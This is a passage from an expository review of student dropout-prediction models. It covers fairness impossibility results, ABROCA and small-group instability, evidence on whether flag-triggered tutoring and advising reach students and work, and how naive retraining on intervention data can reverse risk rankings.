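*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to prove that when two groups have different base rates but equal precision, they cannot have both equal false-flag rates and equal miss rates. (The exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false-flag rate is zero in both groups.) The proof helped explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were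 almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Both claims were right, because the recorded reoffending rates differed between Black defendants (51%) and white defendants (39%).

Equal flag rates conflict with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's flag rate is p × recall + (1 − p) × false-flag rate, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same recall and false-flag rate, their flag rates can match only if recall equals the false-flag rate, which means the model does no better than picking students at random.

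The second well-known result is about scores, so it holds wherever a school sets its threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group;
- students who would fail have the same average score in both groups;
- students who would pass have the same average score in both groups.

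They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction, meaning that students with identical features always have the same outcome.

The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of students who would fail and y the average score of students who would pass, and suppose that both are the same in A and B. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. If x is less than 1, this rearranges to

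y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.667 for A and 0.25 for B, so the only remaining possibility is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the earlier table, the calibrated scores of students who would fail average 51% in A and 40% in B, and the scores of students who would pass average 33% in A and 15% in B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The closer the conditions are to holding exactly, the smaller the permitted departure from equal base rates or perfect prediction. The theorems apply to any method of assigning scores, including a counsellor's judgement. A school whose groups have clearly different base rates therefore has to decide which inequality it can best defend.

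### Choosing between missed students and false flags

Equal recall is often the best choice when help is scarce and does little harm to those who don't need it. A struggling student who isn't flagged loses the chance of tutoring, while a flagged student who would have passed anyway can decline the offer or gain a little from it. Rodolfa and colleagues favour recall for programmes like this because it compares how likely people who need help are to get it in each group. Chouldechova's analysis of harm, by contrast, concerns courts that give high-risk defendants harsher penalties, and explicitly excludes programmes in which a high-risk score brings a benefit.

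*Fairness Theatre* calls missing a student a more insidious error than a false flag, because an adviser never sees the missed student's name. An adviser can discover a false flag in the first meeting, but may learn of a missed student only after the student has failed.

False flags matter more when being flagged can harm a student. Kizilcec and Lee point to the Pygmalion effect, in which teachers lower their expectations of a student and the student then does worse. If the college showed its flags to lecturers, students in A who were on course to pass would face this risk twice as often as those in B, and checking for equal recall would not reveal the difference. The same concern applies if a flag leads to compulsory remedial classes or to advice to leave a demanding degree.

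The college's 60 unnecessary flags also take up 30% of its tutoring, while 140 students who would fail get none. This is a reason to improve precision, whichever group the unnecessary flags fall in. A college that offers optional tutoring in private could reasonably prioritize recall and report false-flag rates alongside it. If the flags go on a record that every teacher can read, the case for equalized odds is stronger.

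### ROC curves and ABROCA

Researchers often compare a model's performance across all thresholds with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-flag rate on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the threshold flags nobody, to (1, 1), where it flags everyone. At 200 places, the college is at (12.5%, 50%) on A's curve and (6.25%, 50%) on B's. A curve closer to the top left corner is better, and the area under a curve is its AUC.

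Comparing two groups' AUCs can hide a difference. If the model ranks A's students better at strict thresholds and B's better at loose ones, the curves cross and the areas may come out equal. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed ABROCA, the absolute area between the two curves, to avoid this cancellation:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt,

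where ROC_A(t) is the recall in group A when its false-flag rate is t. Zero means identical curves. With the calibrated scores above, the AUC is 0.695 for A and 0.722 for B. The curves do not cross, so ABROCA is simply the difference, 0.027.

The ABROCA value is a poor guide to who gets help. It has no sign, so readers cannot tell from it which group the model ranks better, and it includes thresholds the college would never use. Here group B has the better ROC curve, but with 100 places the college finds a larger share of group A's struggling students. This can happen because ABROCA compares the groups at equal false-flag rates, while the college applies one threshold to everybody.

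Chance also inflates ABROCA, because random variation pushes the curves apart more often than it makes them coincide, and every gap adds to the area. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model with an AUC of 0.8 in two equally large groups, so that any gap was due to chance. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The invented college's value of 0.027 is therefore about what an auditor would expect from a model that ranked both groups equally well. Chance values were higher when one group was small or one outcome was rare, and both are common in dropout data.

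An auditor can check whether chance explains an ABROCA value by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating ABROCA each time. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Borchers (2025) found in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* that this test often misses real differences. With 1,000 students in the test data, it reached the usual target of an 80% chance of detection only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with the same reliability often required well over 2,000 students, and more if the groups were unequal in size. The test would often miss gaps as small as those in the Japanese study by Yanagiura and colleagues.

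With enough data, the test can detect much smaller gaps. Dang and colleagues compared students from low-income families with others, using more than a million test predictions, and found ABROCA values of 0.018 to 0.023 that were unlikely to be due to chance. On a smaller Open University dataset, they compared students from the most deprived areas with those from areas of middling deprivation. ABROCA was about 0.004, and shuffling showed no sign of a real difference. An ABROCA value is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and a comparison with chance. Even a gap that is clearly real may be too small to change many students' places on the list.

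### Small groups make every metric unstable

Recall is calculated only from the students who would fail, and even a large college may have few of them. In the example, the 50% recall in each group is based on 160 students in A and 120 in B. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gap in recall runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points, so the true recall could be 56% in one group and 44% in the other. In a group of 30 students of whom 6 would fail, correctly identifying one more of the 6 raises recall by 17 percentage points.

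Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated a model that misclassified 10% of students regardless of group. When one group had 10 students and the other 990, the gap between the groups in one of the error rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points in the middle 90% of runs. An auditor who saw only one run might have concluded that this fair model was biased against either group. Recall, precision and AUC were similarly unstable. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, add that sample size can bias such metrics, which makes comparisons between a large group and a small one especially unreliable.

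Choi and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the records of 3,630 college students. It missed 68% of the women who dropped out and 62% of the men, but the 95% interval for the gap ran from −3 to +15 points. The data are compatible with either no difference or one large enough to matter, so the audit should not conclude that the model is fair. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting intervals and at least two metrics instead of a verdict of "biased" or "unbiased". They calculate the interval for AUC by bootstrapping, or drawing many new samples from the existing records. This works less well for ABROCA because resampling adds random gaps. In some of Dang and colleagues' results, the whole bootstrap interval lay above the measured value, so they relied on shuffling to judge significance.

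Audits that report the largest gap among many groups are especially sensitive to small groups. In Narla (2026), *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, one model tested on the COMPAS data had an equalized-odds gap of 1.0, the worst possible. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and an error rate based on one person can only be 0% or 100%. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.296.

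Leaving out small groups makes the figures steadier, but then nobody checks how the model treats those students. Collecting more data about them can reduce their privacy. Borchers suggests pooling records from several institutions, which would help most where the colleges use the same model and define failure the same way. A college that cannot pool records can still publish the counts behind each rate, so readers can see when a gap depends on two or three students.

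## From flag to help: who is reached and for whom the help works

Equal recall gives struggling students in two groups the same chance of appearing on a list, but they benefit only if several more steps succeed, and groups can differ at each one. A member of staff has to open the list, choose whom to contact and get through to them. The student has to accept the offer and turn up, and the help has to suit the student's problem.

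### How equal flags lead to unequal help

Take the flagged students in one group, and suppose the school means to help all of them. Let r be their risk without help, u their take-up, and e the proportional reduction in failure among those who receive the help. An e of 0.25 means that the help prevents a quarter of the failures that would otherwise have happened. The share 1 − u who get no help fail at the rate r, and the share u who get it fail at the lower rate r(1 − e). The group's resulting failure rate is

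(1 − u) × r + u × r × (1 − e) = r × (1 − u × e).

Suppose a school flags 100 students in group A and 100 in group B, each with a 60% risk of failing. Tutoring prevents 40% of failures among participants in A but only 25% among those in B, where more students have problems that tutoring does not address.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Staff make contact | 95 | 80 |
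| Student accepts | 88 | 60 |
| Student attends | 80 | 40 |
| Would fail without help | 60 | 60 |
| Fail after the offer of help | 41 | 54 |

The failure rates are 0.6 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) = 41% in A and 0.6 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 54% in B. An audit of the flags would find no disparity. To close the gap, the school would have to both double take-up in B to 80% and make the help as effective in B as in A. The first change alone would lower B's failure rate to 48%, and the second alone would lower it to about 50%.

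Multiplying u by recall accounts for the students who would fail but were not flagged. At the audit example's invented college, where recall was 50% in both groups, these values of u and e would cut failures by 16% in group A and 5% in group B.

The formula assumes that students who take up help have the same average risk as those who don't. If B's 40 participants had a risk of 45% and the other 60 students had a risk of 70%, the average would still be 60%, but the help would prevent four or five failures instead of six.

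### Which flagged students staff contact

Many colleges put far more effort into raising alerts than into deciding what should follow them, and at some nobody follows up at all, according to the education technology newsletter On EdTech. Take-up at those colleges is equal across groups, but only because no flagged student gets help.

Where staff do follow up, they use their own judgement, and the best record of this comes from Georgia State University. It was one of 11 universities in a trial called MAAPS, in which specially assigned advisers used alerts and degree plans to support low-income students and those whose parents had not been to college. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advisers acted on information unavailable to an algorithm. They paired students with nearly identical records, randomly swapped the advisers' logged actions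 within pairs, and checked whether the real actions were more closely related to later results than the swapped ones. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, and they made up 67% of the advisers' actions.

That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Students who intend to stay enrolled are more likely to ask for help with next term's timetable, so timetable advice would be linked to staying enrolled even if it had no effect. But the advisers' notes mention money troubles and personal circumstances that ordinary college records leave out. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, as one would expect if advisers were spotting problems missing from the records.

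Judgement of this kind can change which groups get help. After six years, Georgia State students in the programme had a graduation rate seven percentage points higher than the control group. Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023), in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, traced this to Black students, whose rate was 15 points higher. The university did not use race in its alerts, but Black students had received a relatively large amount of advising, which may explain part of their larger gain.

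The result is encouraging but isolated. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial* reports that across all 11 universities, 70% of students in both the treatment and control groups had earned a degree. At the University of California, Riverside, students in the programme were five percentage points less likely than the control group to have graduated or still be enrolled. Ten of the universities stopped the programme after three years, and Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* describes high staff turnover and difficulty setting up early alerts at those sites.

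Discretion can also work against a group. Schechtman and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people followed risk scores selectively and often amplified existing biases. A school that records only which students it flags would not notice if its counsellors rang some families three times and others once.

### Which students accept and attend

Help that students must seek out tends to miss those who need it most. Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025), in *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources*, studied a school system that offered students on-demand online tutoring, and only 19% ever used it. Among students who had recently failed a class with a D or an F, 12% did, and students who were doing well were twice as likely to log on, according to The Hechinger Report's *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring*. The tutoring seems to have been useful, since the researchers report in Brookings'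 *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* that using it made students more likely to pass all their courses. But if only 12% of struggling students use tutoring, even preventing half of its users' failures would reduce the whole group's failure rate by only 6%.

Robinson and colleagues also randomly varied who received messages about the service, in a trial with 4,763 students. Messages to students alone had no effect, while messages to both parents and students raised use by 46%. Use started so low, however, that most students still never tried the service.

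A direct offer to a named student works better. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in Toronto in which teachers, not a model, picked out pupils in grades 4 to 8 who were struggling with online mathematics practice. The tutoring was free and the pupil's own teacher recommended it, but only 45% of the pupils offered it in the first year attended a single session. About 56% of families responded to the invitation, and 82% of those attended a session. That year, families had to fill in a form, open an account on an outside website and book the sessions themselves. In the second year, the organisers asked for a convenient time and set up a weekly appointment, and 83% of pupils attended at least once. The two years differed in other ways too, so the simpler sign-up may not explain the whole increase.

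Attendance after that first session remained poor. Pupils who had started tutoring had a session in about two-fifths of their available weeks. About a third of those who ever attended had stopped by early June, but most of the missed weeks came from pupils who were still taking part. Pupils had a session 61% of the time in the week after a missed one, compared with 67% in the week after a session. Among all pupils offered tutoring, about a third of the available weeks included a session.

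Take-up in the second year was therefore 83% or about a third, depending on whether "receiving help" means one session or a session in a typical week. The formula works with either definition, as long as e is based on the same one. A district will greatly overestimate the benefit if it combines the share of students who ever attended with the benefits of a programme that students attended every week. In Toronto, the offer raised mathematics scores by an estimated 0.055 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.20, which is compatible with no gain.

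More intensive programmes also fail to enrol many of the students they target. Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, followed 2,528 ninth-graders in two urban districts who had at least two of six risk factors, such as poor attendance or failure in two core courses. Staff received the names of 1,575 of them to recruit for a programme with a personal case manager, tutoring and family support. About two-thirds of those 1,575 never enrolled, because staff could not reach them or they declined.

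Jobs, transport and language are plausible reasons for differences between groups. A student whose shift starts at four o'clock cannot stay for tutoring, one who relies on the school bus may have no way home afterwards, and a parent who reads little English may not answer the invitation. There is little direct evidence on how much each barrier matters. Attendance was low even in the Toronto programme, which took place online at home and so required no travel. About a quarter of the missed weeks there included a holiday or a day without classes, and nobody rescheduled the sessions. Tutoring during the school day avoids several of these barriers.

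### Whether flag-triggered help works

Trials of whole early warning systems measure the combined effect of all these steps. In the largest school trial, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues randomly assigned 73 high schools in the American Midwest either to adopt an early warning system or to wait a year (*Getting students on track for graduation*, 2017). The schools had 37,671 students in their first or second year.

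| After one year | Early warning schools | Control schools |
|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to be on track | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. The fall in course failure from 26% to 21% means the system prevented about a fifth of failures, a large effect for a first year. The effect is puzzling because nearly all the schools put little of the seven-step process into practice, and they offered neither more interventions than the control schools nor different ones. Perhaps staff gave the same help to better-chosen students, or paid closer attention to attendance. The trial cannot separate these explanations, and it did not last long enough to measure graduation.

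*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a better-staffed version in 41 high schools in one state. Each school in the programme had a half-time facilitator who brought the warning data to a team of staff and followed up their plans. This cost about $44,000 per school a year, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The programme had no significant effect on either main outcome, attendance rates or credits earned. Fewer students were chronically absent, as in the Midwest trial, but course failure did not differ significantly.

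Mac Iver and colleagues suspect that the comparison schools were already doing much the same thing. If so, the trial measured the benefit of adding extra help to ordinary help, and results from the comparison schools do not show what would happen without support. Both trials found that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence within a year, but neither found that students earned more credits.

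Accurate predictions are not enough to make support effective. In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2022), Plak and colleagues randomly varied whether student counsellors at a large Dutch university received information about each student's risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but the counselling that drew on it neither reduced first-year dropout nor improved grades. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need advice on how to help the students they identify.

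Automated messages also have a weak record. In trials, English universities messaged students with poor attendance about wellbeing services, and Times Higher Education's *Student well-being ‘nudges’ have ‘no measurable impact’* reports that the messages did not affect later engagement. One reason may be that the flags picked out the wrong students. At Northumbria University, a wellbeing survey and an analytics score between them flagged 3,093 students as at risk, but only 261 were on both lists, according to Wonkhe's *Nudge emails don't work but humans do*.

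*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), an evaluation of AI-guided support at a large university, reports a more favourable result. The 1,859 supported students failed fewer courses and got higher grades than similar students without support. But this was a matched comparison, not a randomised trial, and students who accept support may be more determined than those with the same records who do not.

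The dropout-prevention trial by Dee and colleagues shows that the effect of help can change from one year's students to the next. Overall, the offer of a place had no detectable effect on graduation. In one district, however, students who started high school in 2017 were 5.7 percentage points more likely to graduate on time if the programme had tried to recruit them, while those who started in 2018 were 8.8 points less likely. The evidence for the loss was stronger than for the gain, which was only marginally significant.

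In the 2017 group, 27% of control students did not graduate on time, so a gain of 5.7 points means that u × e was about 0.21. Only about 35% of those offered a place enrolled because of the offer, which implies an e of about 0.6 for participants. For the 2018 group, e would have to be negative. Dee and colleagues point out that the 2017 students joined at the start of ninth grade and used more tutoring, which might explain a smaller benefit for the later group but hardly explains harm. They also speculate that being on the programme's list may have kept some students who never enrolled from getting other support. A district that applied the 2017 estimate of e to the 2018 group would have got its sign wrong.

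### Which students gain most

Weak prior knowledge and poverty often go together, but they can have opposite effects on how much a student gains from tutoring. In *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026), tutoring helped students with weaker prior knowledge more, but helped students from poorer families slightly less. A district could therefore find that tutoring narrows the gap between strong and weak students but not the gap between rich and poor. The estimated effects of individual sessions ranged from a loss of about 20 percentage points in performance to a gain of about 20.

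Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, tested a way of giving weaker students more of the tutors' time. The 635 students, in grades 5 to 8 at one American school, practised mathematics in the autumn with IXL, a program that adapts to each student's answers. In the spring, university students joined them by video twice a week during school hours. Students below their grade's median on the previous year's state test got proactive tutoring, in which tutors came to check on them. The other students got reactive tutoring, in which they had to ask for help. The growth figures in the table cover the 287 students closest to the median and compare their progress on a standardised test with typical progress nationally.

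| | Proactive (below median) | Reactive (median or above) |
|---|---|---|
| Students per tutor | about 4 | about 10 |
| Tutor's time per student in a session | about 7.5 minutes | 1–3 minutes |
| Growth with IXL alone | 1.19 × typical | 1.46 × typical |
| Growth with human tutors added | 2.18 × typical | 1.70 × typical |

Among these 287 students, practice time rose by 25% and the number of skills they became proficient in rose by 36%. Their average test growth rose by 61% of the typical amount. The rise for the full sample was 26%, which was not statistically significant.

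The extra test growth went mainly to the weaker students. The estimates also suggest that proactive tutoring helped more the further a student was below the median, though that pattern could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in an earlier study by the same group, human tutors raised the state test scores of students one standard deviation below average by 0.15 standard deviations, with no significant gain overall. But in the full sample, students with reactive tutoring added about 8.0 skills through practice in IXL, compared with about 5.4 for those with proactive tutoring, so the gap in skills widened even though the gap in test growth closed.

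The study's design makes the size of the gains uncertain. Every student had human tutors in the spring, so there was no spring comparison group without them. The winter test marked both the end of the autumn period and the start of the spring one, so unusually low winter scores would make autumn growth look too small and spring growth too large. Proactive students also got several times as much attention from tutors, so we cannot tell from this study whether it matters who starts the conversation. Still, it is a practical example of unequal help that a school might defend on grounds of equity.

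Tutors may be able to reach more students by making several brief visits instead of one long one. Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Brief but Impactful*, studied 191 students who were visited by remote tutors while using the mathematics program MATHia. Students completed more steps per minute during and after a visit, regardless of its length. However, the tutors had been told to prioritise students who were idle or making little progress, and some of those students might have sped up without a visit. Completing steps faster also does not necessarily mean learning more.

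However, weaker students are not always the ones who respond. In an outreach trial at Curtin University in Australia, students who had almost entirely disengaged did not benefit. *Keeping an Eye on Students* describes a German university that emailed warnings to students with a high predicted chance of dropping out. The emails had no significant effect on average, and students who had been inactive did not respond at all. A student who has stopped logging in may never read the email. A tutor's visit is useful to students who are behind but still in the classroom. Schools that fill places from the top of a risk ranking may therefore choose the students whom the available help is least able to reach, which is one argument for choosing students by expected benefit instead.

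### Harm from the label itself

A flag can harm students who receive no help, either through the lowered expectations described earlier or because students who learn of it feel ashamed or give up. Suppose the label raises every flagged student's risk by a proportion h. The failure rate becomes r(1 + h)(1 − ue), and flagging does more harm than good when h is greater than ue / (1 − ue). In the earlier example, that limit is 47% for group A but 11% for group B, because group B has lower take-up and less effective help.

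The size of h in practice remains uncertain. Schechtman and colleagues cite an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which raised concerns that risk scores at universities stigmatise students and could steer minority students into "easier" subjects. These concerns are a reason to look for harm, but they don't measure it. The German experiment comes closer to measuring it, because students received warning emails without tutoring or advising. In degree programmes with a fixed structure, the estimated chance of dropping out rose slightly. But the emails also gave students information, and some may have sensibly left a course that did not suit them. Students who had been active before the warning registered for up to two fewer exams and got modestly better grades, which looks more like replanning than discouragement.

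However, the Dutch counsellors knew which students the system considered at risk, and those students did no worse on average. None of the five outcomes in the Midwest schools worsened either. These results make a large harmful effect across all students unlikely, at least where the staff who see the flags are trying to help. They do not rule out harm to one group, or harm offset by the benefits of the help. To measure the effect of the label alone, researchers would have to randomize whether teachers see a flag while keeping the offer of help the same. Until then, schools can limit the risk simply by restricting who sees the scores. Georgia State, for example, let advisers but not students see them.

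## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it helped to change

When a school helps students whom a model has flagged, the help may change their outcomes. The records of these students are called intervention data. Naive retraining fits the next model to these records as if nobody had received help. The more the help changed a group's results, the further the new scores move from that group's risk without help. As a result, even if the first model scored two groups correctly, the second can reverse their order of risk.

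### What the second model estimates

The standard account of the problem comes from medicine. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, begin with a model ρ₀, fitted before anyone uses a score. In school terms, it estimates

ρ₀(x) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the failure rate of students with features x. No score has influenced anybody yet, so this is their risk without help. Staff then receive the scores and act on them. A model fitted to the results estimates

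ρ₁(x) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X = x, do[ρ₀(x)]),

where do[ρ₀(x)] means calculating the first score and giving it to people who can respond to it.

Both quantities are failure rates for students with the same features, and the dashboard shows staff both under the same name. But the second is the rate among students whom the school has already tried to help. If that rate is low because the help works, a school that treats it as a measure of need will take the help away.

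Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. When a high risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination, few people fall ill, and someone who looked only at the new figures might conclude that vaccination is unnecessary. Similarly, if tutoring helps most students with absences like Dana's succeed, the next model will underestimate the danger of absences and give a low risk score to a new student who has missed as many days but has had no tutoring.

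Better statistical methods do not remove the error. Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which a crude first model, with only two possible scores, misjudged the true risk without intervention by an average of 12.4 percentage points. A logistic regression fitted to the same kind of data, from before any intervention, was off by 5.6 points. When they fitted the regression to data from after the crude model had triggered interventions, it was off by 21.5 points.

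### The retraining recursion

The school now gives staff ρ₁, which changes who gets help, and the results become the data for ρ₂. For students with given features, let h(z) be the failure rate that follows when staff receive the score z. Repeated naive retraining is then

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ),

where e numbers the epochs, the periods in which one model is in use. (This e is a counter and has nothing to do with the effect of help, for which the letter stood earlier. Likewise, h is now a function and not the harm done by a label.)

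The equation assumes that every epoch brings new students, that the school fits the model perfectly to the latest epoch's data alone, and that neither the students' underlying risk nor the staff's response to a given score changes. No real school meets all these conditions, but they remove every other source of error, so whatever goes wrong is due to the feedback.

The function h slopes downward when a higher score brings more help and more help lowers the risk. Liley and colleagues write the slope as a sum of products, one for each circumstance that help can change, such as absences. The first factor in the product for absences is the change in absences per unit of score, which is negative because staff do more to reduce absences when the score is higher. The second is the change in risk per additional absence, which is positive. The product is therefore negative. The other products are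 also negative, so the slope is too.

Retraining leaves a score z unchanged if h(z) = z, and such a score is called a fixed point. If h is continuous and decreasing, it has exactly one fixed point. Because h(z) is a probability, the difference h(z) − z is at least 0 at z = 0 and at most 0 at z = 1. The difference decreases continuously between these points, so it equals zero exactly once.

Whether the scores reach the fixed point depends on how steep h is. Suppose a score is 10 points above the fixed point and the slope is −0.6. The next score will be about 6 points below it, the one after that 3.6 points above, and the error will keep shrinking toward zero. With a slope of −1.2, the error grows to 12 points and then 14.4. Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, scores that start anywhere else never settle and end up alternating between two values.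 If the slope stays shallower than −1 over the whole range that the scores visit, they settle.

One of the paper's examples of oscillation uses h(z) = 1 / (1 + (1 + z)⁸). The successive scores are 50%, 4%, 43%, 6% and 39%. The swings narrow for a while, but the scores end up alternating between about 33% and 9%, although in every epoch half of the students would fail without help.

### Performative prediction

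Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it performs the apology, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. (Perdomo later led the study of Wisconsin's dropout model.)

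They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ. Retraining chooses the next parameters to fit the data that the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use. A model can have either property without the other.

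Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data do not change too much in response to the model. Their proof requires ε < γ/β, where ε is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model, γ describes the curvature of the chosen error measure, and β describes how fast its gradient can change. For a single score and squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the steepest slope of h, so the condition becomes ε < 1, the same condition that guarantees convergence in the recursion.

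A school that uses a threshold can violate the condition. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, everyone fails if the score is below 50% and everyone passes if it is 50% or higher. This would happen if a school gave help that always worked to everyone at or above the threshold. The function h then jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%, so no score satisfies z = h(z), and retrained scores alternate between 100% and 0%. The performatively optimal score is a constant 50%, the lowest score that triggers the help. It is a poor forecast, since everyone passes, but every other constant score has a larger error once its own effects are included.

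A stable model suits some purposes, such as telling a driver how long a route will take after other drivers have seen the same forecast. But a counsellor deciding whom to help wants to know what would happen to each student without help, and a stable model does not estimate that. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) makes a related point about early warning systems, which is that districts predict graduation because they intend to change it. A measure of forecasting error does not include that goal unless someone adds it.

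A model that has stabilized under retraining can still be unfair. In simulations in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), ordinary retraining settled on a model whose error differed more between groups than that of the fairness-adjusted alternatives.

### Example 1: places that switch between groups

A school has two groups of students, A and B, with 100 students in each. Without help, 60% of A and 40% of B would fail. The school can help 100 students each year, and help halves a student's risk of failing. For simplicity, the model assigns every student the average risk of their group, and the school helps the students with the highest predicted risk. Each year, the school refits the model using only the latest year's results.

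| Year | Scores (A / B) | Who gets the places | Failures (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 40% | A | 30 / 40 |
| 2 | 30% / 40% | B | 60 / 20 |
| 3 | 60% / 20% | A | 30 / 40 |

In year 1 the help works so well that A fails less often than B. The refitted model therefore ranks B first, and the school moves all the places to B. A's failure rate returns to 60% and B's falls to 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points, double the 20-point gap with no programme. The students in A who start in year 2 need help as much as those who started in year 1, but none of them gets any.

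The programme still prevents failures every year, since 100 students would fail without it. But 80 fail in years when B has the places, compared with 70 when A has them, so the switch causes 10 extra failures as well as widening the gap.

Engineers would call this negative feedback, because a high score sets off changes that bring the score down. Negative feedback does not guarantee stability, as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Here, all the places move at once, so each correction overshoots. The two groups would have the same failure rate, 36%, only if A had 80 places and B had 20. A school that fills places strictly from the top of this ranking would not reach that split.

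Training on more years of data delays the switch. If the school uses the latest four years, A's average after one year of help is (60 + 60 + 60 + 30) / 4 = 52.5%, above B's 40%. The average falls to 45% after the second year and 37.5% after the third, so B gets the places in year 4. The table shows the same calculation for three training windows, assuming the school has enough records from before the programme.

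| Data used | B first gets the places | After that | Long-run failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year | Year 2 | Every second year | 75 |
| Latest two years | Year 3 | Every third year | 73 |
| Latest four years | Year 4 | Every fifth year | 72 |

A longer window makes the switch rarer, but the gap is still 40 points whenever it happens. If the school kept all its data forever, in the long run A would lose the places about one year in five.

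*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result for retraining on a mixture of past datasets when the problem has a stable point. Averaging the latest two datasets allowed convergence when the data reacted up to about 15% more strongly than the limit for the latest dataset alone. In the oscillating example with the eighth power, this averaging would make the scores settle at about 19%. But the paper also shows that the choice of datasets to mix does not change the stable points, and 19% is still far below the 50% risk without help.

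Labels that arrive late have a different effect from long windows. Suppose the outcome is graduation, which takes four years to observe, and the school uses only the latest cohort with known results. The models for the first four cohorts are trained on students from before the programme, so A gets the places each time. The next four models are trained on cohorts in which A had help, so B gets the places for those four years. Staff would see years without any change in who gets the places, and might mistake the switch in year 5 for a real change in the students.

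### Example 2: graded help that reverses the ranking

Many schools adjust the amount of help to the score, for example by offering more sessions to students at higher risk. Suppose the help prevents a share kρ of failures among students with score ρ, where k is the share that the maximum amount would prevent. If r is the risk without help, then

h(ρ) = r(1 − kρ).

Setting ρ = r(1 − kρ) and solving gives the fixed point

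ρ* = r / (1 + rk).

The slope is −rk. Since neither r nor k can exceed 1, the scores always settle unless both equal 1.

Suppose r = 0.6 and k = 1 in group A, and r = 0.5 and k = 0.2 in group B. Group A has the greater need and benefits more from help.

| Model | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% |
| Second | 24% | 45% |
| Third | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| Fourth | 32.6% | 45.5% |
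| Fifth | 40.4% | 45.5% |
| Settled | 37.5% | 45.5% |

From the fourth model onward, A ranks below B and receives less help per student. A student in A would have a 60% risk of failing without help but receives the amount of help meant for a student with a 37.5% risk. The score is accurate in the usual sense, because 37.5% of A's students do fail.

Taking reciprocals gives a simple rule for when this happens:

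1/ρ* = 1/r + k.

If k is the same in both groups, the scores move closer together but their order never reverses. With k = 1 in both groups, they settle at 37.5% and 33.3%, so a 10-point difference in need looks like one of about 4 points. The order reverses when A's k exceeds B's by more than 1/0.5 − 1/0.6, or 0.33, and here the difference is 0.8. Naive retraining therefore lowers a group's priority more when help works better for that group.

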